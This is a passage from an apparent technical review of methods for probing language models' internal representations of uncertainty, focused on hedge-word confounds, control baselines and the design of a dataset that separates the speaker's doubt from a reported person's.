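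Probes transferred even less well to longer texts. Srey and colleagues had the models write about people, books, cities and other subjects, and split the texts into single claims. A probe trained on 256 of Qwen3 8B's claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set, but averaged 0.62 on eight other sets. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which requires no training, averaged 0.68.

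They also had a second model read the claims and used its activations instead of the writer's. This often worked about as well, and sometimes better. The second model's activations can contain the writer's uncertainty only as far as it shows in the text. A correctness probe can therefore succeed by recognising claims that are likely to be wrong whoever makes them, for example because they give precise details about an obscure person.

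### Combining the labels to find wrong answers

Ji and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy and expressed doubt identify hallucinations, which they define as wrong answers other than refusals. They combined the two measures in a logistic regression. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Expressed doubt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
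| | NQ-Open | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| | PopQA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| | PopQA | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The combination beat semantic entropy alone every time, but often only slightly. When Ji and colleagues replaced the computed entropy with a probe's prediction, so that they no longer had to sample answers, the combined AUROCs for Llama were 0.74, 0.57 and 0.75.

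Refusals may explain the large gain for Qwen on PopQA. Qwen refused 37% of those questions, and under this definition a refusal is never a hallucination. Expressed doubt can therefore help by identifying refusals, even if it reveals nothing about Qwen's confidence in its other answers.

The opposite problem arises if researchers count refusals and openly doubtful answers as errors, because a probe can then score well at detecting errors mostly by finding answers that already warn the user. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separated these answers from confident errors and re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detection methods flagged openly doubtful answers more often than confident errors. They also found that activations were more informative than the model's output about errors that persisted however they reworded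 the question, which is where a correctness probe would be most useful.

### Whether uncertainty and correctness share features

In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for separate signals of uncertainty and correctness in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B by examining cases where the model was unsure but right or sure but wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands.

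The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options. Patel and colleagues measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities that the model gave to the four options. They called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain, and left out the rest. Two comparisons then sorted the features:

- Uncertainty features are more active in uncertain correct answers than in confident correct ones.
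- Incorrectness features are more active in confident wrong answers than in confident correct ones.

In Llama, 700 features passed only the uncertainty test, 255 passed only the incorrectness test, and 102 passed both. Patel and colleagues then removed features by setting them to zero and had the model answer again. Removing a single uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Most of the incorrectness features they tested had almost no effect when removed. Removing random features also had almost no effect, but removing 55 of the features that had passed both tests raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and lowered average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. The model became far more confident but only slightly more accurate, so confidence and accuracy can change largely independently.

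The features that passed both tests were also the best predictors of correctness. Just three of them, from one layer, predicted it with an AUROC of 0.79, close to output entropy's 0.81. When the model answered only if a classifier using these three features gave it at least a 60% chance of being right, it answered 53% of the questions and got 81% of those right.

The evidence for separate incorrectness features is much weaker. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead of comparing the extremes, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept that classification, and most of the others passed both tests. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the 255 may have passed by chance. This is consistent with the experiments, which found that the features neither affected the answers nor helped predict errors.

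## Probes that detect hedge words instead of doubt

In this small invented dataset, every "uncertain" sentence contains "might", "perhaps" or "doubts", and no "certain" one does:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The bridge might be closed. | uncertain |
| Perhaps the ferry is running. | uncertain |
| Mary doubts that the museum is open. | uncertain |
| The bridge is closed. | certain |
| The ferry is running. | certain |
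| Mary knows that the museum is open. | certain |

A program that outputs "uncertain" whenever it finds "might", "perhaps" or a form of "doubt" gets all six sentences right. It would also get a thousand new sentences right if the researcher built them in the same way. To match it, a probe only has to find a direction in the hidden states that indicates whether one of the three words occurred.

Word lists also do well on real text. In the CoNLL-2010 competition on hedge detection, Tjong Kim Sang scored each sentence only by its highest-scoring cue word and reached an F1 of 82.0% on biological texts and 62.8% on Wikipedia. *Cross-Genre and Cross-Domain Detection of Semantic Uncertainty*, by Szarvas, Vincze and colleagues, likewise observes that a finite dictionary of cues is enough to identify uncertainty in most cases, though the cues vary by genre and subject.

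*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) provides direct evidence that word detectors contribute to trained probes. It traces which features inside a model influence a probe's score. One feature that influenced a sentiment probe responded to superlatives and intensifiers in praise, but also to the same words in proper names, where they don't express praise. A doubt probe could similarly respond to "might" in "The army attacked with all its might".

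### The answer letter in "Mapping Clinical Doubt"

Comparing sentences in pairs doesn't solve the problem if the two sentences differ in something besides doubt. Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, used 3,114 pairs to find out where language models represent linguistic uncertainty. Despite the title, the sentences come from a collection of persuasive claims released by the AI company Anthropic, rather than from clinical text. One example is "Individuals must take responsibility for online privacy without excessive government mandates."

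The researchers turned each claim into a pair as follows:

1. They replaced the modal verb, here "must", with a gap.
2. They asked the model to fill the gap and offered two options, "A) must" and "B) might".
3. They supplied the answer themselves, adding "A" for the certain version and "B" for the uncertain one.
4. They recorded the hidden state at the final token, which is that letter.

Their measure, Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty (MSU), is the average distance between the two hidden states at layer ℓ:

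MSU(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(certain) − hᵢ(uncertain)‖

N is the number of pairs, and the double bars give the straight-line distance between two vectors. In Llama 3.2 1B, MSU rose from 2.67 at layer 0 to 31.96 at the final layer, 15. It also rose with depth in two smaller Qwen models, and plots of the hidden states showed separate clusters for the certain and uncertain versions. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the models represent uncertainty as a high-level feature of meaning, which deeper layers progressively encode. They suggest this may be universal among models that generate text from left to right.

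The published design allows a simpler explanation, that the two clusters are the prompts that end in A and the prompts that end in B. The two versions of a prompt are identical up to the last letter, and both contain "must" as well as "might". Their hidden states are also identical up to that point, so any difference at the last token comes from the choice between "A" and "B". The hidden states for two different letters would differ whatever the options meant, though the model may also look up which word the letter stands for and represent the completed sentence as more or less certain. In every example the paper prints, the certain word is option A, and the paper doesn't describe switching the order.

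Switching the order in half of the pairs would not be enough to correct MSU, because a distance has no sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the letter moves the hidden state by 3 along one axis and certainty moves it by 1 along another. The difference between the versions is (3, 1) when the certain word is A and (−3, 1) when it is B. Both differences have length √10, so averaging the distances still gives √10. If the researcher averages the differences before computing the length, the letter's effect cancels out, leaving (0, 1), which has length 1.

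The study also needs baseline pairs in the same format whose options don't differ in certainty, such as "A) bridge" and "B) tunnel". If the distance rises just as steeply for these pairs, the rise has nothing to do with uncertainty. This could happen because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and hidden states often get longer with depth. The distance increases from 2.67 to 31.96, almost exactly twelvefold. If all the vectors were 12 times as long at the last layer as at the first, the distances would grow by that much even if the vectors' directions had not changed. Dividing each distance by the typical length of the hidden states at that layer would correct for this.

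The same problem affects comparisons between models. Sridhar and colleagues call Qwen1.5 the most sensitive of the three because its average MSU is 17.0, against 9.4 for Llama. But Qwen1.5 might just have larger activations.

Replacing "must" with "might" also changes the kind of claim, not just its certainty. "Individuals must take responsibility" states a duty, while "Individuals might take responsibility" most naturally describes what could happen. The models may still represent uncertainty as Sridhar and colleagues suggest, but these distances can't establish that.

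### How much the words alone can predict

To find out how accurate a probe could be by detecting words alone, a researcher can train a second classifier on the same sentences without the model's activations. A bag-of-words classifier uses only how often each word occurs. A common version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that occur in few texts.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares TF-IDF with a method that uses language models' activations. For detecting toxic text, TF-IDF reached an AUROC of 0.90, close to the 0.93 and 0.95 reached with activations from two models. For sentiment, TF-IDF reached 0.83, against 0.97 with activations. The paper attributes the larger gap to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. Doubt probably involves both kinds of case, since "perhaps" is as easy to spot as a swear word, but "nobody doubts" has to be read as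 a phrase. A probe and the TF-IDF classifier it is compared with should also be trained on the same number of examples. With only 500 labelled examples instead of about 5,000, TF-IDF's AUROC for toxicity dropped to 0.84, which would make a probe trained on more examples look better than it is.

Another baseline uses the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer has processed the text. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports both baselines for a probe that distinguishes ten emotions:

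| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on input embeddings | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

The 63.6% is weaker evidence that the model represents emotions than it looks when compared with chance, because more than 54% is possible from the words alone. Layer 11 adds only nine points. The probe with shuffled labels doesn't reveal this, because shuffling also breaks the connection between the words and the labels.

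If a doubt probe reads the full stop, its embedding baseline has to average over all tokens in the sentence. The full stop's embedding is the same in every sentence, so a probe on it alone could do no better than chance, and any above-chance result from a later layer would look impressive.

A probe that clearly beats these baselines is using more than word counts, but the extra information could be as simple as word order. If it doesn't beat them, it may still be detecting doubt, but the researcher can't tell from these sentences.

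### Control tasks with random labels

These baselines measure what the words can predict. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead tests how easily a probe can memorise words from the hidden states. A control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

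They tested this on part-of-speech tagging (identifying nouns, verbs and so on), using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The neural network was just as accurate as the linear probe on the real task, but it could also memorise nearly all the random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. The linear probe was slightly less accurate but more selective on layer 2 than on layer 1. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from layer 1, which helps with tagging.

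However, a probe may still detect hedge words instead of doubt after it is moved to a layer where the words are harder to identify. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds signs that wording can strongly influence the middle layers even where a linear probe has more trouble recovering the exact token.

A control task for doubt would give each hedge a random label, for example 1 for "might" and 0 for "perhaps". With only three hedges, almost any probe could memorise the labels, so its selectivity would be low even if it detected real doubt on the main task. A longer list of hedges would make the labels harder to memorise, but the control still wouldn't rule out the most likely shortcut. Hedges occur in similar contexts, so their hidden states probably have something in common, and a probe can detect this shared property without being able to tell "might"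 from "perhaps". Such a probe would do well on the main task and badly on the control, so its selectivity would be high even though it detected only hedge words.

High selectivity is not enough to conclude that a representation encodes doubt, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property in question.

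Control tasks also face more general objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so a probe does best by pure memorisation. The same would apply to "may", which can express possibility or permission. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights, so it also depends on what the hidden states contain. Researchers still use control tasks. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), for instance, combines random word labels with an embedding baseline.

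### Hedges held out of training

A researcher can also train a probe on some hedges and test it on others. *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026) applies this idea to metaphors, comparing a classifier's results on verbs it was trained on with its results on new verbs. For doubt, one could train on "might" and "perhaps" and test on "possibly" and "doubt", keeping "doubtful" and "doubts" out of the training data too.

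If a probe fails on the new hedges, it has probably memorised the old ones. If it succeeds, it has learned something more general, but that could still be the property that hedge words share. The test is more informative for metaphors, because many verbs can be literal or metaphorical, so the classifier has to use the context. A probe doesn't need the context in the invented dataset about the bridge, the ferry and the museum, and adding "possibly" to the test wouldn't change that.

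*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested whether 20 features associated with expressed uncertainty in a set of stories would have a similar effect in another task. While Qwen3 4B responded to probable and improbable items, the researchers fixed the features at their values from the stories or up to five times higher. A second model rated how certain the responses sounded. Stronger interventions made responses to improbable items sound more uncertain, but the effect on probable items was small and didn't grow with the strength of the intervention.

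This supports Ji and colleagues' finding that a direction in the hidden states affects how doubtful a model sounds. But features that only made the model more likely to write "perhaps" could produce the same ratings. The experiment also doesn't show what these features detect when the model reads somebody else's sentence.

### Sentences that contain a hedge without doubt, or doubt without a hedge

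The most direct test uses sentences in which the word and the doubt don't occur together. In these invented examples, the question is whether anyone doubts that the bridge is closed:

| Sentence | Hedge word | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The sign with the word "perhaps" on it is wrong: the bridge is closed. | "perhaps", mentioned as a word | no |
| The bridge is closed, so you may take the ferry. | "may", giving permission | no |
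| There is no doubt that the bridge is closed. | "doubt", denied | no |
| The bridge is closed. Mary's line in the play is "Perhaps it is open." | "perhaps", in a quotation | no |
| Either the bridge or the tunnel is closed. | none | yes |

If we add "may" to its list, the word-counting program gets all five wrong. A probe that gets them right must account for how the sentence uses the word, at least for the types of sentence in the test. It could still have learned a few fixed phrases, such as "there is no doubt", so the test should include several wordings of each type that don't appear in the training data.

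The labels need care. "There is no doubt that the bridge is closed" expresses certainty, but "No doubt the bridge is closed" often expresses a guess. Quoted hedges can also express real doubt, for example if the quotation comes from a letter Mary wrote rather than from a play.

Clear examples of doubt without a hedge word are hard to write. "The key is in one of the two boxes" expresses certainty about that claim but normally suggests that the speaker doesn't know which box. A quizmaster who has hidden the key could say the same thing. Adding "and I haven't looked in either" makes the doubt clearer, as long as the example's label refers to a specific claim, such as that the key is in the red box.

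**How often "may" and "must" express certainty or doubt.** Modal verbs can concern knowledge or belief (the epistemic sense) or permission, obligation or ability (the root sense). *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) cites corpus studies of how often each sense occurs. In mostly written American English, 83% of uses of "may" are epistemic, compared with 16% of uses of "must". A classifier that treated every "may" as a hedge would therefore be wrong about one time in six. In recordings of English-speaking mothers and their young children, it would be wrong more than half the time, because 56% of the uses of "may" are root.

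Lists of confidence words don't show whether a word expresses the writer's own certainty or doubt in a given sentence. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) uses a list of 65 expressions of certainty, including "must" and "no doubt", and a list of 70 hedges, including "could" and "reportedly". But in written English, "must" usually states an obligation or something similar, and "reportedly" shows that a claim comes from someone else.

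Başar and colleagues also tested whether models' internal vectors distinguish the two senses. They averaged the vectors for "may" in each sense and classified new occurrences by which average was closer, then did the same for "must". The table shows the percentage of correct classifications for three of their seven models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Context sentence | "may", root | "may", epistemic | "must", root | "must", epistemic |
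|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 26 | 99 | 99 | 8 |
| GPT-2 | yes | 97 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| Pythia 6.9B | no | 27 | 99 | 98 | 19 |
| Pythia 6.9B | yes | 90 | 100 | 93 | 93 |
| RoBERTa | no | 95 | 99 | 95 | 87 |
| RoBERTa | yes | 100 | 100 | 93 | 95 |

Without context, the method assigned nearly every "may" in GPT-2 and Pythia to the epistemic sense and nearly every "must" to the root sense, which are also the usual senses in writing. The method did much better with RoBERTa, probably because RoBERTa uses the words on both sides. In "Alex must be at school", "be" makes the epistemic sense more likely, but it comes too late to affect a left-to-right model's vector for "must". A probe that reads the hidden state at the hedge could therefore confuse permission with doubt even if the model resolves the ambiguity by the end of the sentence.

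The two sets contain different sentences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. The sentences with context were written for an experiment and strongly favoured one sense, while those without context were labelled automatically, with some errors. All the models are also small by current standards.

Quotations can also distort a count of hedge words. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge who was to blame in personal conflicts described on Reddit. To measure how confident the explanations sounded, they took the number of certainty words minus the number of hedges, per 100 words. They counted every "may", "might" and "could" as a hedge, even where the word didn't express doubt, and they left quotations in. If a model quotes somebody's "maybe I overreacted", that person's doubt counts as the model's.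 They report that quotations are rare in these explanations and have little effect on the averages. That is plausible for their data, but there would be many more quotations if a doubt probe were applied to news reports or court transcripts.

They also checked "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", which they had considered including. None of the 200 uses they sampled expressed uncertainty. About two thirds were moral judgements, such as "Your reaction is reasonable".

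A simple rule for negation doesn't solve the problem either. The rule ignores a marker if a word such as "not" or "no" is among the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as confident. But it would also ignore the real hedge "perhaps" in an invented answer such as "It was not wrong, perhaps."

Once the data contain the same hedge with and without doubt, a stronger control is to train a second probe on labels shuffled within each hedge. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem, because its probes could score well by inferring a hidden state's position instead of its content. It therefore trained control probes after shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. This shuffling would not lower the score of a probe that used only position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average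 AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A control for doubt would shuffle the labels among sentences with the same hedge. Suppose that 60 of 100 sentences with "may" express doubt and 40 give permission (the numbers are invented). After shuffling, 60 sentences still have the label "uncertain", but they are chosen at random. Detecting "may" works equally well with both sets of labels, so a probe would do better on the real labels only if it could separate the two uses. The control would be useless on the six-sentence dataset, which has only one sentence with "might", an uncertain one, so shuffling can't change its label.

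A probe that passes all of these tests may still respond the same way to Mary's doubt and the speaker's. To check this, a researcher needs swapped-holder pairs, in which Mary and the speaker exchange attitudes.

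## Building a dataset that crosses the degree of doubt with its holder

In a dataset that separates Mary's doubt from the speaker's, each sentence has two labels, one for the speaker's degree of doubt about p and one for Mary's. Every combination of the two labels occurs equally often for every proposition. Without this balance, a probe could predict one label from the other, for example if Mary were usually certain when the speaker had doubts.

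The smallest version has one proposition, two holders and two degrees. All the sentences about Mary and the bridge are again invented.

| | Mary is certain | Mary doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is certain | I am certain that the bridge is closed, and Mary is certain of it too. | I am certain that the bridge is closed, but Mary doubts it. |
| Speaker doubts | Mary is certain that the bridge is closed, but I doubt it. | I doubt that the bridge is closed, and Mary doubts it too. |

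### The swapped-holder pair

The two sentences with "but" are a swapped-holder pair. They have the same number of words, and each contains one expression of certainty and one of doubt. A program that only counts expressions of doubt therefore gives them the same score, even though their labels are opposite. It labels the other two sentences correctly because both holders have the same attitude in each. Even with random guesses on the pair, its accuracy on the speaker's label is about 75% over the whole grid, so the researcher has to check accuracy on the pair separately.

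The words in the pair aren't quite identical, though. "Am" occurs only when the speaker is certain, and "doubts" only when Mary doubts. A classifier that looks for these two verb forms gets both labels right for all four sentences. There are at least three ways to remove this cue:

- Past-tense verbs: "I was certain that the bridge was closed, but Mary doubted it" and "Mary was certain that the bridge was closed, but I doubted it".
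- Two named people: "Tom is certain that the bridge is closed, but Mary doubts it" and "Mary is certain that the bridge is closed, but Tom doubts it".
- The same attitude verb for both holders: "I consider it certain that the bridge is closed, and Mary considers it doubtful" and "Mary considers it certain that the bridge is closed, and I consider it doubtful".

Both sentences in each of these pairs use the same words, so counting words can't distinguish them. But the past tense changes the holder, because someone who says "I doubted it" had doubts earlier and may have none now. With two named people, neither holder is the speaker, so the pair can only show whether a probe separates two reported people. Using the same verb avoids both problems. "Consider" always goes with "I" and "considers" with "Mary", whatever their degree of doubt, so the verb forms don't reveal the labels.

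The sentences must still differ in word order to mean different things, so a program that counts four-word phrases could tell them apart by looking for "Mary considers it doubtful". To detect a probe that relies on such phrases, the test should include other constructions, such as "To me it seems certain that the bridge is closed, and to Mary it seems doubtful."

### Four degrees, uncommitted speakers and first-person reports

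The frame with "consider" extends easily to four degrees:

"I consider it ___ that the bridge is closed, and Mary considers it ___."

Filling each gap with "certain", "probable", "possible" or "doubtful" gives 16 sentences. In four of them, both holders have the same degree of doubt. The other 12 form six pairs in which the two holders swap degrees. All 16 sentences can use "and", which avoids revealing whether the holders agree, as a choice between "and" and "but" would.

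"Possible" is the least precise of the four words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer an explanation for this range in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024). In their model of how people judge statements about someone's beliefs, each expression has a minimum probability. The minimums that best matched human ratings were 0.20 for "might", 0.30 for "may", 0.70 for "likely" and 0.95 for "certain". Someone who is 90% sure that the bridge is closed is above the minimum for "might", so in this model they also think that it might be closed.

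Percentages are less vague than words like "likely". *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) includes sentences of the form "I am 80% confident that", with values from 0% to 100%. A researcher could add such sentences as a further test, because a probe that tracks the degree of doubt should give similar scores to "likely" and to a percentage that people consider equivalent.

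For an uncommitted speaker, it is safer to state the lack of commitment ("I take no position on whether the bridge is closed, and Mary considers it doubtful") than to delete the speaker's half of the sentence ("Mary considers it doubtful that the bridge is closed"). *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a report with "thinks" suits a speaker who doesn't know whether the reported belief is true, or who knows it is false, but not one who knows it is true. Readers may therefore infer something about the speaker's opinion from the report alone. When the lack of commitment is stated, the speaker's label is "open", which is not a degree of doubt. Combining this fifth option for the speaker with Mary's four degrees brings the grid to 20 sentences.

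**First-person reports.** Sentences with only one attitude make a useful separate test:

- "I consider it doubtful that the bridge is closed."
- "Mary considers it doubtful that the bridge is closed."
- "It is doubtful that the bridge is closed."

A probe for the speaker's doubt should give high scores to both the "I consider" and the "It is" sentences. If it responds only to "I consider", it may have learned to detect the word "I" next to an expression of doubt. With four degrees, there are 12 sentences per proposition that each mention a single degree. These sentences can't replace the grid, because a probe that detects the degree and ignores its holder will often be right.

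### Nuisance factors and how to control them

If the speaker always comes first, the last adjective in the sentence always describes Mary's attitude. A probe applied at the full stop could then detect the most recent adjective and appear to track Mary's attitude. Writing every combination in both clause orders and reporting the results for each order would expose this. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, did this for stories about colours. In one test, two people paint the same cup in different colours, and an observer sees only one of them do it. In 87% of cases, the small model Qwen2.5 3B correctly named the colour the observer would believe the cup to be. But its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between stories where the painter she saw acted first and stories where that painter acted last, so part of its success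 came from a bias towards one position.

Steele and colleagues also show why both attitudes should appear in the sentence. In a test of what one character thinks another believes about a cup's colour, a 3B model got 94% right when the text mentioned only one colour, which it could simply copy. When the text mentioned two colours, its accuracy was 28%, because it tended to give the cup's real colour.

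Even if the dataset includes both clause orders, whichever clause comes second is closer to the token where the probe reads the hidden state. A short neutral ending, such as "This was on Monday", gives every sentence the same last words. Varying the length of this ending shows whether the probe still works when both attitudes are further from that token. Inserting remarks between the clauses, as Zheng and colleagues did in their Moorean sentences, can change the first clause's distance from the token without changing the second's.

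**Names and pronouns.** A researcher should use many names for the reported person and pair each name with every degree of doubt equally often. Repeating the name is better than using "she" or "he". *BLiMP* (2019), a collection of minimal pairs for testing English grammar, warns that some of its items depend on the gender people associate with names such as Mary.

The speaker's "I" can't be replaced in the same way, and models may handle it differently. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on questions such as "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" On false statements, the models confirmed the speaker's belief 54.4% of the time and the beliefs of named people 80.7% of the time. The pairs about Tom and Mary serve as a control. If a probe can tell Tom's doubt from Mary's but not Mary's from the speaker's, the difficulty may lie with "I".

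**Negation.** Doubting p means leaning towards not-p, so a probe that seems to detect doubt may actually detect rejection of p. "I consider it certain that the bridge is not closed" separates the two, because the speaker rejects p, that the bridge is closed, without any doubt. Before labelling such a sentence, the researcher has to decide what the labels measure. This speaker ranks below someone who considers p doubtful if the labels measure how probable the holder considers p, but counts as certain if they measure how far the holder is from certainty in either direction.

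Pairing each proposition with its opposite, here that the bridge is open, prevents a word such as "closed" from becoming associated with one side. Negating the attitude verb is less useful, because "Mary doesn't consider it certain that the bridge is closed" is compatible with anything from strong suspicion to disbelief.

**Truth and plausibility.** Every proposition occurs with every combination of labels, so its plausibility can't predict the labels. It can still affect how people and models interpret a sentence. *Projection inferences* shows this effect in people. Participants imagined overhearing someone called Scott ask a question like "Does Cole know that Julian dances salsa?" They also read a fact that made the dancing more or less plausible, such as that Julian was Cuban or German, and then rated whether Scott was certain that Julian danced salsa. The experiment combined 20 clauses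 like "Julian dances salsa" with 20 verbs and similar expressions, and the analysis included 505 people. For every expression, the more plausible participants found the clause, the more certain they thought the speaker was.

How much a statement's truth affects models' accuracy depends on the degree of doubt expressed. Nguyen and Salim asked ten models questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", with 18 expressions in place of "believe". The right answer was always yes. After "I vaguely remember", the models were right 50 percentage points more often for true statements than for false ones, but after "I seriously doubt" they were right 14 points less often. When the questions gave confidence as a percentage, the five largest models answered at least 73% correctly for both true and false statements at every level from 0% to 80%. At 100%, their accuracy on false statements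 fell by 18 to 48 points. Much of this seems to come from models checking whether the statement is true instead of answering the question, since an instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false statements in all four groups of expressions. A dataset should therefore record whether p is true and allow a separate analysis for each degree of doubt.

The main grid can use statements that nobody can check, such as those about an unnamed bridge. A second set should then contain pairs of true and false statements that are as similar as possible. Suzgun and colleagues provide 500 such pairs, including "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994" and the same sentence with "the UK" in place of "Japan".

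In *Intensional Gaps*, Kane, Gantt and White (2021) removed the effect of plausibility by asking people about sentences like "A doubted that C happened", because a reader has no prior opinion about C. This works well for measuring what a verb means, but the sentences don't look like ordinary text, so a probe trained on them might fail on ordinary sentences.

**Sentence length.** "I am certain that" is one word longer than "I doubt that", and a probe can exploit that difference. In the frame with "consider", all 16 combinations of degrees have the same number of words. The sentence that begins "I take no position on whether" has one more word, unless Mary's clause comes first. A model may also split a rare adjective into several tokens, so the researcher should count tokens as well as words. A classifier that uses only the token count will show whether length still predicts either label.

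Plain assertions and factive verbs are unsuitable for the grid because they make some combinations of doubt and holder sound odd. "The bridge is closed, but Mary doubts it" is a normal sentence, but making the speaker the doubter gives "The bridge is closed, but I doubt it", a version of Moore's paradox. Zheng and colleagues found that models can detect such oddness, so a probe could use it to identify this combination. "Mary knows that the bridge is closed, but I doubt it" has a similar problem, because "knows" commits the speaker to the bridge being closed.

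Other wordings may be awkward in less obvious ways, so people should rate how natural the sentences sound. Kane and colleagues used existing ratings of this kind to choose their verbs, with a cut-off of about 4.5 on a 1-to-7 scale for most constructions and about 6 for the type with the noisiest ratings. If a wording sounds wrong in one combination, the researcher should remove it from the entire grid, because removing only the odd sentence would make some combinations of labels rarer than others.

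### Checking both labels with readers

The labels come from the template, so readers may not agree with them. Checking them requires two questions about each sentence:

- How likely does the speaker think it is that the bridge is closed?
- How likely does Mary think it is that the bridge is closed?

Readers could answer from 0 to 100 or choose "can't tell", which should be the usual answer when the speaker takes no position. Existing studies tend to ask only one such question. Belem and colleagues asked about the reported person, and *Projection inferences* asked about the speaker. For a sentence such as "A boasted to B that C happened", Kane and colleagues asked about A's beliefs in some items and B's in others, but not about the speaker's.

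It would be best to have separate groups of readers rate Mary's certainty and the speaker's, because someone who has just rated Mary's may exaggerate the contrast when rating the speaker's. The most informative comparison is between sentences that differ only in Mary's degree of doubt. If readers rate the speaker as more certain, on average, when Mary is more certain, they are treating her opinion as a clue to the speaker's. The two labels are then not independent in readers' interpretation, even though the template varies them independently.

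Kane and colleagues arranged their items in lists of 32 and tried to balance each list so that the average answer would fall near the middle of the scale. A person who sees mostly very likely statements may otherwise rate a moderately unlikely one as extremely unlikely. They also added four items with obvious answers to each list to identify careless participants. Ten people rated each list.

### Counting the items and splitting the data

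Suppose the dataset has the following factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Propositions (100 statements and their opposites) | 200 |
| Combinations of the speaker's and Mary's attitudes | 20 |
| Clause orders | 2 |
| Constructions ("consider" and "seem") | 2 |
| Sets of adjectives | 2 |

One set of adjectives could be "certain", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful", and the other "evident", "likely", "conceivable" and "dubious". The number of sentences is

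200 × 20 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32,000

The one-holder sentences add 200 × 12 × 2 = 4,800, for a total of 36,800. People need to rate only a sample of these. Each proposition occurs in 160 grid sentences, so five propositions give 800 sentences to rate. With two questions per sentence and ten answers to each question, that makes 16,000 ratings, or 500 lists of 32.

All sentences about a proposition and its opposite must stay in the same part of the data. If the probe were trained on some sentences about the bridge and tested on others, the test would partly measure what the probe had memorised about the bridge. One possible division uses 120 propositions for training, 40 for choosing the layer and other settings, and 40 for the final test.

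The probe would train on only one construction and one set of adjectives, which gives 120 × 20 × 2 = 4,800 training sentences. The 40 test propositions then provide four tests of 1,600 sentences each:

| Test | Adjectives | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| New propositions only | same | same |
| New adjectives | new | same |
| New construction | same | new |
| New adjectives and construction | new | new |

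Each test contains 960 sentences in which the holders have different degrees of doubt, forming 480 swapped-holder pairs. A drop in performance with the new adjectives would suggest that the probe relied on particular words, and a drop with the new construction would suggest that it relied on particular phrases or positions. The researcher should repeat the training with the other adjectives and the other construction, because one set may be harder than the other.

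The 160 sentences about each proposition are nearly identical, so a test on 1,600 sentences provides much less statistical evidence than a test on 1,600 unrelated examples would. Margins of error should therefore come from resampling whole propositions together with their opposites. Adding new propositions would improve the dataset more than adding variations on the existing ones.

### What existing datasets vary

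As of late 2026, no published dataset appears to contain every combination of the speaker's and a reported person's degree of doubt for the same propositions. One reason may be that most research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, treats beliefs as either true or false, as *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025) notes. *OmniToM* (2026), for instance, labels story characters' beliefs by properties such as whether they are true and whether they concern somebody else's beliefs, but not by how certain the character is.

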